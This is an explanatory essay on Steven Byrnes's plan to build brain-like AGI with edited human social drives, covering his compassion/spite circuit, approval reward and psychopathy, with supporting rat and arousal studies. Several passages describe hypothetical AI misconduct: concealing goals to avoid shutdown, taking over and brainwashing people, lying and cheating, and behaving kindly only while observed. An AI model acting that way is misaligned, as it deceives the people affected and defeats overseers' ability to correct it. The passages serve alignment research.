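# Steven Byrnes's plan to give AI human social instincts, and the objection that humans can be bad

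## What Byrnes proposes to copy, and why

Steven Byrnes is a researcher at the Astera Institute who works on the alignment problem, which is how to build an artificial intelligence with the motivations its designers intended. He studies one hypothetical kind of system, brain-like AGI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is software that can figure things out and get things done across the whole range of tasks that people and their institutions manage. It is brain-like if it works by the same principles of learning and motivation as the human brain, whether its programmers took those principles from neuroscience or discovered them independently. Nobody has built such a system, but Byrnes expects that somebody will and that it will probably kill everyone. He studies it because of that danger, and compares his job to working on earthquake safety.

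One of Byrnes's proposals is to work out which innate drives lie behind human compassion and conscience, edit them, and write them into the AGI. The obvious objection is that psychopaths, tyrants and decent people who went bad all have human drives too. How strong this objection is depends on exactly what Byrnes wants to copy, and understanding that requires his account of how the brain works.

### The two subsystems

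In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. He says the first group, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. These parts start life with random settings and produce useless output until experience tunes them. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, whose wiring the genes specify. Byrnes compares its contents to what programmers call business logic, such as the code in a tax program that attaches a particular form if the company is in Texas. One of its rules gives a cold person goosebumps. Another makes an underfed person hungry and starts rewarding the cortex for finding food.

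Mice illustrate why a brain needs both subsystems. They have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when they see an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a diving bird. The genome could not have attached this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex starts blank and no gene can specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent birds. In people too, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce. It is therefore hard to explain how the Steering Subsystem could reward somebody because a friend is happy. Byrnes's answer is a hypothetical compassion/spite circuit.

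Byrnes uses "reward" in the sense it has in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and becomes more inclined towards whatever brought reward. The reward function is the rule that scores how good or bad the system's present situation or thought is. Byrnes holds that the Learning Subsystem does reinforcement learning (among other things) and that the Steering Subsystem supplies the reward. A squirrel's cortex and a human cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel ends up burying nuts because its brainstem rewards different things. An innate drive is one component of this reward function. Wanting to get out of debt, by contrast, is a goal that grew out of innate drives and a great deal of learning.

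Byrnes also makes the strong claim that all human desires, including the wish for justice, trace back directly or indirectly to the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes (2026) gives several reasons in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. If the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, always returns zero, the program makes random moves forever and never starts fighting for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting and sociability, and others that coordinate aggression. Neither point is decisive for humans, and Byrnes himself lists people who disagree. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If they are right, some of what makes people moral may sit outside the part of the brain that Byrnes wants to copy.

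Brain-like AGI poses a safety problem because its programmers could write any reward function into its source code, such as one based on a company's bank balance or progress on a better solar cell. Some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence to develop, but social drives are not, since some people with psychopathy lack them and are still capable. So an AGI will not become kind just by becoming intelligent. Programmers can't rely on trial and error either. Today, when an agent misbehaves, researchers switch it off, change the reward function and run it again. Byrnes expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee being switched off and guard against it, for instance by concealing its goals.

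### Two routes

Byrnes sees two broad ways to fill the slot. In the first, controlled AGI, the designers choose a specific goal and make the system pursue it. The goal could be to do whatever its supervisor asks, or to design a solar cell without causing a catastrophe. Byrnes has sketched a crude version in which the AGI watches many videos while people mark the moments that show human flourishing. The marks train an internal detector for that concept, and the AGI then gets reward in proportion to how strongly each of its thoughts activates the detector. Anyone who relies on such a system has to trust that the designers picked the right goal and that the system actually adopted it.

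On the second route, social-instinct AGI, the designers reverse-engineer the drives behind human social and moral intuitions, improve them where they can, and install them in the AGI. They trust this process to form the AGI's goals instead of specifying the goals themselves, and they may not know in any detail what those goals will be.

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* recommends research on both controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI. The two approaches can be combined. A controlled AGI might also have social drives as a safeguard against wildly unexpected behaviour, and a team debugging a social-instinct AGI would want control methods. Nobody knows yet whether either approach is feasible, or which would be more desirable if both were.

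Byrnes later stopped treating the two routes evenly. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he still had severe doubts about both, and had come to see them as two points on one spectrum ("I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks"). He worried that an AGI built by the controlled route would keep learning after its designers gave it a desire, and that as it acquired new concepts and options, the desire might no longer point at what they meant. He was also bothered that no agent with such a motivation system has ever existed. By the time of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he was "much more pessimistic" about the controlled route than about the one based on social drives.

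The *Notes* also describe a problem with single-minded goals that is relevant to the change. Byrnes does not know how to take a complicated idea in ordinary language, such as what people would want if they knew more, and make it the goal of a ruthless optimiser. He has ideas for installing simpler goals, but those cause other problems. An AGI that wants people to be pleased with its answer now will tell them what they like to hear, and one that wants them to be pleased in the long run has a reason to take over and brainwash them.

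From the start, Byrnes has proposed to copy human social instincts selectively. The original series proposed to leave out schadenfreude, teenage rebellion, rage and the lust for power. The *Notes* repeat that "we should not be slavishly copying human social instincts into AGIs" and add bloodlust and status-seeking to the list. Byrnes already accepts that human nature includes cruelty, so a critic who points this out is not disagreeing with him. A separate and harder question is whether the bad drives can be removed without damaging the good ones.

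### What the human example proves

The main argument for copying any human social instincts is that at least a few humans turn out wise and kind, so some mechanism exists that can produce wise and kind agents. Nature offers no such example of a controlled AGI. A starker version of Byrnes's argument appears in both *My AGI safety research* and the *Notes*. If humans can do things that ultimately lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and if humans cannot, we are lost whatever we build.

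This is a decent argument for a research programme but a much weaker one for trusting any particular machine, because it shows only that the mechanism can produce kindness, not how often it does. In other people, the same mechanism coexists with cruelty. The argument also depends heavily on the AGI being "sufficiently human-like". Each edit that removes a bad drive makes the AGI less like humans, the only example we have, so the editing that answers the critic also weakens the analogy. And when humans do bring about something good, they usually do it as a society of rough equals who keep an eye on one another. At the end of 2025, Byrnes's biggest worry about this route was that the drives might only work under those conditions.

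Byrnes recognizes the gap between possibility and assurance, and makes it precise by distinguishing two kinds of safety argument. The easy kind is that the AGI falls within the human range in every respect, so whatever we observe in people will hold for it too. The hard kind is that we understand exactly how innate drives combine with life experience to produce moral intuitions, and can use that understanding to design an AGI that develops a character we like. Byrnes inserts a placeholder for the evidence behind the hard argument, which would fill a whole textbook that nobody has written.

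Only the hard argument is available, because the AGI will not be within the human range in every respect. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. The reverse-engineering will also be incomplete, and Byrnes suggests that a realistic hope is to understand the 20 percent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 percent of human social behaviour. The deliberate edits take the AGI further outside the human range. Its intelligence may do so too, since it could have ten times more virtual neurons than would fit in a skull, and Byrnes does not know how that would affect its motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness among humans, citing the mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley as two very clever people of whom only Noether was good. Even if there were a link, he would hesitate to assume that it held so far outside the range in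 which it had been observed.

Testing the AGI in a sealed environment and inspecting its internal workings could add evidence, but Byrnes doubts that they would suffice without the theory. According to the *Notes*, he next planned to start on the missing textbook by explaining how genetic differences in the strength of innate drives lead to different adult personalities. Until something like it exists, the human example is a reason to explore this approach but offers little assurance that it would be safe.

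### Why a good upbringing is not enough

Byrnes sums up the proposal in a formula that he calls somewhat oversimplified:

(appropriate innate social instincts) + (appropriate life experience) = (an AGI with prosocial goals and values)

People new to the subject often want to skip the social instincts and simply raise the AGI in a loving family. Byrnes replies that upbringing isn't enough without the right instincts. He points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with affection and firm boundaries, and that the stories often end with somebody losing a limb.

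Byrnes's favourite statement of the point is an old essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called "Detached Lever Fallacy". Parental love works on a child because the child has machinery that responds to it, much as a lever works only while it is attached to something. An AI that only wants to maximise the number of paperclips will still want that however kindly it is raised. Designers who want a machine to become kind when people treat it kindly have to build in that response, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be easier to build in unconditional kindness. The plus sign in Byrnes's formula is therefore a little misleading, because experience acts through the drives and a good upbringing can't work without the right ones.

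Bieger and colleagues (2015) argue instead that proper education is our best hope of making AGI safe, and that any practical AGI will begin in a relatively harmless, baby-like state. They observe that a complex learning system's behaviour depends on more than its design and initial state, so no mathematical guarantee of safety is possible. That is a fair objection to anyone who expects the reward function alone to determine how an AGI behaves. But it doesn't answer the wolf example, because education can matter a great deal and still require the right kind of pupil.

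Jilk and colleagues, in "Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety" (2017), propose reverse-engineering the human social drives, installing them in an AGI, and then raising it in a loving human family. Byrnes agrees about the drives and thinks the upbringing would probably work, but he doubts that it is necessary or practical.

His practical objection is that live conversation with human parents would make training too slow. Silicon chips switch roughly ten million times faster than neurons. Even if programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at spreading work across parallel parts, a brain-like AGI would still run a thousand times faster than a person, and could get through twenty years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of conversation would then take up nearly all the training time. A team that insisted on these conversations would fall behind rivals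 who had persuaded themselves that they could do without them.

Byrnes therefore hopes that an AGI could learn mostly by watching people, for example in videos, which programmers can speed up. He relies on the anthropologist David Lancy, who concluded that direct teaching plays only a small part in how cultures pass on their skills. Programmers could also choose which people in the videos the AGI admires. By 2026 Byrnes had narrowed this hope. In the *Notes*, videos can supply the experience an AGI needs to care whether other people are happy, but it learns to care what people think of it only from people who react to it. So he adds conversation with live humans, which gives up some of the time saved by using videos.

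A brain-like AGI keeps learning after its release, and Byrnes suspects that in the long run its drives and the real world will shape it more than its early training does. He makes an exception for an AGI that acts irreversibly, or rewrites its own code, while the effects of that training are still fresh.

### Language models and the scope of the plan

Byrnes's plan is for brain-like AGI, which does not exist yet. When pressed, he expects a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, but allows that it could come sooner or later. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, agrees with him that the way the brain's steering system trains its learning system could be among the most useful things neuroscience can offer alignment.

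The AI systems people use today are large language models (LLMs), which get most of their abilities from imitating human text. Byrnes does not expect them to become AGI. In *My AGI safety research* he guessed that they would plateau first, though he acknowledged that they hadn't yet. His test is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue over several years with no human help. In early 2026 he judged that LLMs fell "wildly, comically short".

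Measurements of their progress give his guess little support. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (March 2025) put the best model at about one hour and found that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. Models have since gone well past an hour. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, which are very different from running a company for years, so Byrnes could still be right.

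*My research agenda and work*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues instead that developers will most likely reach dangerous AI by adding continuous learning and better self-direction to language models. It treats Byrnes's scenario as an alternative that could overtake them. If the post is right, the reward function slot matters less than Byrnes thinks, and the main question is what language models have already absorbed from people.

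In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien*, Byrnes (2025) says that LLMs already behave to some extent as if they wanted approval, because they learned by imitating humans, who do want it. Optimists find this hopeful, while pessimists call the behaviour fake or brittle and expect it to break down as the models grow more powerful. Byrnes doesn't pick a side ("Beats me"). But he is confident that brain-like AGI will not want human approval unless its programmers write that desire into the reward function, which he says they don't yet know how to do.

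## How the brain might produce compassion, spite and the wish for approval

Programmers who wanted to give an AI a desire for approval would first need to know what to write in its reward function. The human brain produces this desire, and Byrnes has been trying to work out how since 2019. He published his answer, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in 2024 and last revised it in May 2026.

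### The symbol grounding problem

The cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so they come without labels. Byrnes pictures its contents as an enormous list of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". When Jun tells someone that Xiu finds them cute, that person's cortex records the news somewhere in this list. If Jun had named Fang instead, the data would look much the same, but the person might feel very differently. An innate circuit has to respond to that difference without access to what the entries mean. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

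Byrnes explains in an earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), that the genes can't wire the right neurons to the circuit, just as they can't attach a mouse's escape reaction to its learned concept of a bird. Saying that the brain learns the connection isn't enough, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that shows when it was right, and the source of that signal is just as hard to explain. Byrnes admits that there may be no solution, in which case his picture of a cortex that learns from scratch would be wrong. He doesn't believe this, but his case depends on finding a mechanism that could work.

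### Four ingredients

Suppose Zoe walks into her colleague Tom's office looking stressed. Byrnes needs four ingredients to explain how this could produce a signal in Tom's Steering Subsystem that somebody else is stressed.

Byrnes starts with crude detectors in the brainstem that need no learning. One responds to skittering spiders, though a centipede may also set it off and an odd-looking spider that sits still may not. He argues that nearly all animals also have detectors for their own species, since they mate with, fight and raise their own kind and treat nothing else the same way. In humans, these would respond to faces, voices and the way people walk. When Zoe comes in, they set off what he calls the social attention reflex, a fast, involuntary shift of attention like a startle. Tom's Steering Subsystem now has a signal that a person is present, but no information about who she is or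 how she feels.

People also react to things they only think about. Someone who is told there's a spider behind them gets nervous without seeing it. Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors, small learning circuits that he places mostly in and around the amygdala. Each one takes in what the cortex is representing, predicts whether a particular innate reaction is coming, and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. Once trained, its prediction alone can set off the reaction. So Tom's social attention reflex can fire at home that evening when he merely remembers Zoe.

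In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why the brain needs a predictor that can trigger real punishment at the mere thought of something. If only the sight of a spider brought punishment, a person could close their eyes and feel better, and would soon learn not to worry about spiders they can't see. The fear lasts because the thought of the spider brings punishment too. The same mechanism can keep Tom caring about a friend who is far away.

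The third ingredient controls what the predictors learn by limiting when they learn. A person can look at a swamp while picturing a singer's new dress, so the visual concepts active in the cortex don't always match what the eyes see. When something grabs the person's attention, those concepts have to match what is in view. Byrnes thinks interoception, the sense of one's own body, works the same way. While Tom attends to his pounding heart, his concepts for bodily feelings have to match his actual state. A predictor that learns only at such moments will learn which of his unlabelled concepts go with real physiological arousal, the body's momentary alertness. Byrnes calls this predictor an interoceptive concept finder. It has to stop learning at other times because somebody reading about a character in a rage may feel only slightly angry, or not angry at all, and learning from that moment would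 weaken the link between the concept and the real feeling. It can still produce output while it isn't learning.

When Zoe sets off Tom's social attention reflex, it briefly draws his attention away from his own body. His concepts for feelings then no longer have to match what he feels, so they fit themselves to the rest of his thought, which is about Zoe. Her tense face activates his concept of stress, and this sets off the concept finder, which was trained on his own stress. A gate lets the finder's output through only while the social attention reflex is active, so any signal that gets through carries information about how somebody else seems to feel.

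Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and differs from ordinary empathy because Tom doesn't have to share Zoe's stress, see things from her side or wish her well. It covers only feelings, such as pain and arousal, not what Zoe sees or thinks.

One reader proposed a simpler mechanism, in which people respond innately to each other's facial expressions, including some too brief to notice consciously. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, and that people quickly become aware of other things that trigger innate reactions, such as a ball flying at their face. The reader also asked why people don't reward themselves all day by deciding that their friends are happy. Byrnes answered that what people see and know limits what they can think, so they can fool themselves only indirectly and some of the time. He withheld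 part of his reasoning because it involves details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to discuss in public, so that answer is hard for others to check.

### The compassion/spite circuit

The same route can carry a signal that Zoe seems to feel pleasure or displeasure. To turn this into a social instinct, Byrnes adds a friend/enemy parameter, which is positive for people who feel like allies and negative for people one hates. He also adds Tom's own arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake with this person. Byrnes describes the circuit in words and diagrams, without an equation, but a simplified version is a product:

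reward = arousal × friend/enemy value × the other person's apparent pleasure

If no person is in mind, the reward is zero. In an invented example, Zoe's pain counts as −6 on the scale of pleasure and Tom's arousal is 0.5. If she is a friend, with a value of +1, his reward is 0.5 × 1 × (−6) = −3, so her pain is unpleasant for him and he has a motive to relieve it. If she is an enemy, with a value of −1, his reward is +3 and he enjoys watching her suffer. If she is a friend and also his boss, his arousal might be 1, which would double the punishment to −6. Byrnes gives the example of a neighbour and a boss whom he likes equally, although the boss's feelings affect him more.

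In the formula, arousal only multiplies, but Byrnes believes that very high arousal can also be unpleasant in itself, as when somebody feels overwhelmed, so even a happy friend could be too much. He has also suggested that arousal might amplify everything good or bad, not just social feelings. That fits poorly with his account of psychopathy, in which low arousal weakens sympathy but leaves hunger at its normal strength.

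A bigger gap is how the brain sets the friend/enemy parameter, which decides whether Tom helps Zoe or gloats. Byrnes mostly leaves this to other circuits that he hasn't worked out. He guesses that the brain gradually comes to treat someone as a friend if good things happen around them, for example if they hand over food when one is hungry. He also expects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of neurons that suppress each other, as those for hunger and fullness do, so nobody can seem like both a friend and an enemy at once.

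Sympathy can fail at any term in the product. Tom may not be thinking about Zoe, or he may see her as an enemy, as unimportant, or as all right when she isn't. The reflex may also not fire when he looks at somebody, for instance if he attends to a deformity instead of the face. Because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to him, he has a motive to bring about any of these failures, most easily by looking away. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people sometimes keep looking than that they look away, and part of his explanation is that they like to imagine how compassionate they seem.

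### Approval, pride and fear

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you at the time.

| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want my friends to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: I want my friends to feel good about me |
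| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with my enemies |

The same mechanism also explains the right-hand column. Tom's social attention reflex fires most when Zoe looks him in the eye, talks to him or says "hey", and at those moments she is usually thinking about him. So he learns to want her to be pleased with him, as well as pleased in general.

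Byrnes's impression is that compassion and the wish for approval vary fairly independently from person to person, even though his theory says a single circuit produces both. To show how this could happen, he imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when somebody is thinking about her, so her desire for admiration ends up stronger than her compassion. He suspects that many autistic people show the reverse pattern, because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. The theory also seems to predict that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion. Byrnes calls this a weak prediction and hasn't checked it.

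Byrnes used to think that people want the approval of those they like or admire. He now thinks they want the approval of anyone who feels important to them, unless they see that person as an enemy. His nine-year-old, for example, constantly tries to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him.

Since thoughts alone can bring reward, Tom can get a small dose of Approval Reward when nobody else is there, by imagining how he would look to somebody he admires. Byrnes guesses that people do this 10,000 times a day, usually without noticing, and he thinks the result is what we call pride. His best example is his own urge to reread one of his posts after somebody important to him compliments it. He has concluded that, as he rereads, he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

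This also affects which desires people regard as their own. When people think about themselves, they tend to imagine how they look from outside, so a desire that others admire feels good to think about. Somebody who likes both solitary walks and reading in bed will see the walks as what they really want and the reading as a bad habit if their friends admire walkers, and the reverse if their friends admire readers. If Byrnes is right, Approval Reward can make other people's standards feel like convictions, and can give people some reason to behave well when nobody is watching. But the standards can be anything, so somebody whose friends admire ruthlessness will take pride in being ruthless.

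A reader pointed out that Approval Reward is better at explaining why people follow norms than why they enforce them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see such punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes answered that people first get angry with those who make their lives worse, for reasons unrelated to approval. Everybody then learns to read anger as a sign of what a person values, and after that, showing anger at liars can win approval from people who value honesty.

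Researchers on social status distinguish prestige, which comes from being admired, from dominance, which comes from being feared. Byrnes attributes prestige to Approval Reward and proposes a separate drive to feel feared for dominance. Its circuit would run alongside the compassion/spite circuit and work similarly, but its signal would be that the other person seems afraid or submissive, as a rat does when it rolls onto its back. Evolution could easily have favoured such a drive, since an animal that others submit to gets food and mates without fighting. The circuit could misfire when a bully threatens both Tom and his friend and the friend gives in, because Tom would find the friend's submission rewarding. Byrnes suggests blocking the circuit whenever Tom himself is afraid.

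### How good is the evidence?

Byrnes says he is less confident about the later parts of his argument. He considers the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the other two ingredients. He calls the particular circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". In May 2026 he was still rewriting his account of the third and fourth ingredients to remove errors.

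Byrnes's reasons for believing in transient empathetic simulations are mostly indirect. He notices that he feels proudest at the exact moment he imagines a friend being impressed. He also argues that such simulations would arise automatically if the rest of his model is right, and says he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. Those last two arguments won't persuade anyone who doubts that the cortex starts blank.

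Byrnes also cites two experiments on rats. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues trapped one rat in a small restrainer with a door designed to open only from the outside, and put a second rat in the arena for an hour a day over twelve days. The free rats all came from a white strain. Six of eight learned to release a cagemate, and ten of twelve learned to release strangers of their own strain. Only four of sixteen learned to release strangers of a black-and-white strain, but eight of twelve did so if they had once lived with one black-and-white rat for about two weeks. The researchers also had black-and-white mothers raise white pups from birth. As adults, five of eight of these rats released black-and-white strangers, while only one of eight released strangers of its own strain.

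The groups were small, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if rats had a friend/enemy parameter that they learn from experience with one animal and extend to others like it. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues attribute the helping to a rodent form of empathy. Another of their results fits the simple product less well. The rats moved around more before releasing a cagemate than before releasing a stranger, which the researchers took as a sign of greater arousal, yet they were no more likely to help the cagemate. This is weak evidence, though, because speed of movement is a poor measure of a signal that lasts a fraction of a second. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, found an effect of strain or familiarity in only four of seven studies.

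In the other experiment, reported in *Prosocial Choice in Rats Depends on Food-Seeking Behavior Displayed by Recipients* (Márquez, Rennie and colleagues, 2015), rats chose between the arms of a double T-shaped maze. The choice could benefit another rat and made no difference to the one choosing. The rats did help, but this depended on whether the other rat behaved as if it was looking for food. *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task* (Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues, 2015) used a similar maze and also found that rats chose food for both animals more often than chance.

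Byrnes warns that both experiments he cites could be explained without his circuit. Rats might squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and other rats might find the squeak rewarding without simulating anyone's feelings. The finding that help depends on visible food-seeking fits this simpler explanation at least as well as his own. *Multimodal cues displayed by submissive rats promote prosocial choices by dominants* (Gachomba, 2023) does too. Byrnes also couldn't find any evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate. The experiments are therefore evidence that rats help selectively, but they don't show that a single circuit produces both compassion and spite.

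Some readers worry that the theory is too flexible. In the comments on *Social drives 1*, one of them raised several awkward cases, including envy of a friend who wins a prize, admiration for a rival, and compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes had an answer to each. For example, he doesn't regard envy as a social instinct, and he thinks that people who admire an enemy switch between seeing that person as a "friend" and an "enemy" within a second or two as their attention moves. The reader replied that "it feels like you are adding more gears to your model as you go" and couldn't tell whether the answers came from a consistent model.

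The reader then proposed a test. Researchers could record the electrical activity of the cheek muscles used to smile and the brow muscles used to frown, while prompting people to switch quickly between thinking about what is admirable and what is blameworthy in the same person. If Byrnes is right, activity should alternate between the two sets of muscles, and they should seldom be active together.

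Byrnes doubts that this experiment would settle anything. Nobody would know what the subjects were thinking about, and a prompt might remind them of something embarrassing from school. Nobody knows how facial expressions map onto the innate signals either, so a smile and a frown that seem to coincide might occur in quick succession. He adds that an experiment can only favour one hypothesis over another, and he usually struggles to find even one that fits everything he knows. He says he is "acutely aware" of the risk of making up stories after the fact.

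Byrnes's objections to this test are reasonable, but they also weaken his case, because much of his evidence comes from everyday examples like the boss and the neighbour. If he could explain either result of a laboratory experiment, he could probably have explained the opposite everyday examples too. The theory therefore depends on what researchers can find in the brain.

Nobody has yet located the cell groups that Byrnes's proposed circuit requires. He guesses that the friend/enemy neurons are in the medial hypothalamus and that the social attention reflex is somewhere in the hypothalamus too. He suggests first finding an innate detector, such as the one for faces, then tracing where its outputs go and studying each destination in turn. He also hopes for a connectome, a complete map of the connections in a brain. He thinks one for a mouse is possible within years, and one for a primate or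 even a human before AGI if somebody pays for it. Such a map could show whether plausible wiring for the circuit exists, but researchers would still have to learn what each cell group does in a living animal.

The hypothalamus is small, deep in the brain and hard to study, and human social instincts may differ from those of rodents. Byrnes also complains that orders of magnitude more research goes into how the cortex models the world than into the circuits behind social instincts. If that continues, researchers may learn how to build a brain-like AGI before they know which drives to give it.

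## Psychopathy and cruelty: can the bad drives be left out?

Even researchers who understood all the brain's social drives would still have to decide whether to copy them into an AI. Some people are psychopaths, who have a lasting lack of empathy and guilt, or sadists, who enjoy other people's pain. Cruelty by ordinary people is more troubling. Many people in slave societies loved their own children but felt very little for the slaves, and most people who take part in massacres have no disorder that would explain their actions. If cruelty is part of how normal social drives work, an AI that has those drives may be cruel too.

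A capable AGI might also do more damage than the best-known human villains. *Reimagining malevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that psychopaths who are not impulsive may do more harm in the long run than very violent people, because others tend to imprison or kill the violent ones. An AGI without sympathy could be patient in the same way as the less impulsive psychopaths.

Byrnes would compare human social drives with the alternative. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from a team that has already built a "ruthless sociopath AI", which lies and cheats whenever that benefits it, because nobody gave it social drives. Human drives sometimes produce psychopaths, but that doesn't make them worse than a reward function that, in his view, reliably produces something like one. The important question is whether programmers can make psychopathy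 less likely in an AI than it is in humans.

### Psychopathy as a low setting

Byrnes thinks low physiological arousal is the root cause of psychopathy. Because arousal multiplies the output of the compassion/spite circuit, low arousal weakens both sympathy and the wish for approval, and with them guilt and pride. He assumes that arousal doesn't multiply hunger or most other drives, so those keep their normal strength.

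Suppose that Tom's arousal when he thinks of his friend Zoe is 0.05 instead of 0.5. Her pain still counts as −6, but its effect on him is now only 0.05 × 1 × (−6) = −0.3, instead of −3. If hurting her gets him something worth +2, he now comes out ahead (2 − 0.3 = +1.7), whereas before he would have come out behind (2 − 3 = −1). He doesn't hate her, but her pain no longer outweighs the things he wants.

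The same arithmetic implies that psychopaths should get little pleasure from cruelty. If Zoe is Tom's enemy, her pain now brings him only +0.3 instead of +3. Byrnes attributes the cruelty of some psychopaths to boredom. People with chronically low arousal look for stimulation, and tormenting a person or an animal provides some.

His hypothesis also explains why psychopaths play for pity, a habit that the psychologist Martha Stout treats as a warning sign. Most people dislike looking pathetic in front of those whose admiration they want. Someone who hardly feels Approval Reward doesn't have this aversion, so for them asking for pity is just an effective tactic.

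Byrnes doesn't apply this explanation to everyone with antisocial personality disorder, the official diagnosis that overlaps most with psychopathy. He thinks the diagnosis groups together people who have something like an anger disorder and people whose arousal is constitutionally low, and that "sociopath" in popular culture usually refers to the low-arousal group.

Many psychopaths want power, though, which is hard to explain if their social drives are weak. Byrnes answers that they care little about being admired for its own sake, but that the separate drive to feel feared may be strong in some of them. He also suggests that they may seek prestige for what it gets them. The first answer is hard to reconcile with *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, where arousal also scales the drive to feel feared, so low arousal should weaken that drive too. He could say that some psychopaths start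 with an unusually strong version of the drive, but nothing else in his theory predicts that.

He objects to the word "deficit" for any of this. He pictures a dial that everybody has, which is at an unusual setting in psychopaths, and he expects that a child born with that setting would become a psychopath even in a home that used only praise and rewards. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, also place human behaviour on a single spectrum from selfish to selfless. But people could differ along such a spectrum for many unrelated reasons, so a single spectrum doesn't imply a single dial.

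### Is arousal really low in psychopaths?

Michael Lorber pooled 95 studies in *Psychophysiology of Aggression, Psychopathy, and Conduct Problems* (2004). Many measured skin conductance, which tracks arousal because it rises when people sweat. Psychopathy was associated with low skin conductance and smaller reactions to events, while aggression was associated with larger reactions. This pattern is roughly what Byrnes would expect if callous people and angry people are different groups. The heart rate findings fit his view less well, since Lorber linked a low resting rate to aggression and conduct problems but not to psychopathy.

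In *A Longitudinal Study of Resting Heart Rate and Violent Criminality in More Than 700 000 Men* (2015), Antti Latvala and colleagues studied far more people but used a cruder measure. They took the heart rates that the Swedish military had recorded when the men were about 18 and followed the men for up to 35 years. After adjusting for health, intelligence and social background, they found that men in the slowest fifth, at 60 beats a minute or fewer, had a 39 percent higher risk of a conviction for violent crime than men in the fastest fifth, at 83 or more. But the great majority of men with slow heart rates were never convicted of a violent crime, and nobody tested the men for psychopathy. Men with slow heart rates also had more accidents, which suggests that some of the effect comes from fearlessness or thrill-seeking and has little to do with sympathy.

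Macmillan's *53.2 Personality Disorders*, a textbook chapter, describes another Swedish study, which measured adrenaline in 13-year-old boys. Those who were later convicted of crimes, between the ages of 18 and 26, had lower levels in both stressful and calm situations. Prison can't have caused a difference that came years before the conviction, but again, the study was about crime.

None of these measures closely matches the quantity in Byrnes's theory, which is a jump in arousal that lasts a fraction of a second when somebody thinks of a particular person. He notes that pupils show changes over about a second and that skin conductance is slower. A resting heart rate doesn't measure such jumps at all. Indifference could also cause the low arousal, rather than follow from it as Byrnes's theory requires, because a man who doesn't care that somebody is in pain has no reason to get worked up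 about it.

Researchers have long doubted the low-arousal theory. *Psychopathy and arousal*, a 1977 review, concluded that psychopaths' arousal varies more widely than other people's, and suggested that it changes faster and further. On that view, the multiplier would be erratic rather than low.

The idea that the diagnosis mixes different kinds of people has better support. Verona and Patrick, in *Psychobiological Aspects of Antisocial Personality Disorder, Psychopathy, and Violence*, describe two clusters of traits in the standard psychopathy checklist. One goes with low anxiety, little empathy and social dominance, and the other includes impulsiveness and a hot temper. Psychiatric Times (2026) similarly distinguishes planned aggression, which involves low arousal, from reactive aggression, which involves high arousal. The match with Byrnes isn't perfect, because the checklist puts proneness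 to boredom in the same cluster as the hot temper, while he blames boredom on low arousal. Low arousal seems a plausible contributor to psychopathy, but nobody has shown that it is the root cause or that it works by multiplying social rewards.

### How a copy could go wrong

If Byrnes is right, programmers have an advantage over nature because they can choose how strong each drive is. Research on what goes wrong in people would then help programmers avoid it in machines, as *What is malevolence* also suggests.

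But the circuit multiplies its terms, so any term near zero has the same effect as low arousal. An AGI would be just as indifferent if its detectors seldom recognised anyone as a person, or if it gave everyone a friend value near zero. The right strength also depends on the AGI's other rewards. A punishment of −3 keeps Tom from taking a gain of +2 but not one of +20, and a company could easily set the reward for profit that high without meaning to create a psychopath. Such an AGI could still understand people very well and learn that it benefits from being kind while they are watching, which would make the fault hard to spot.

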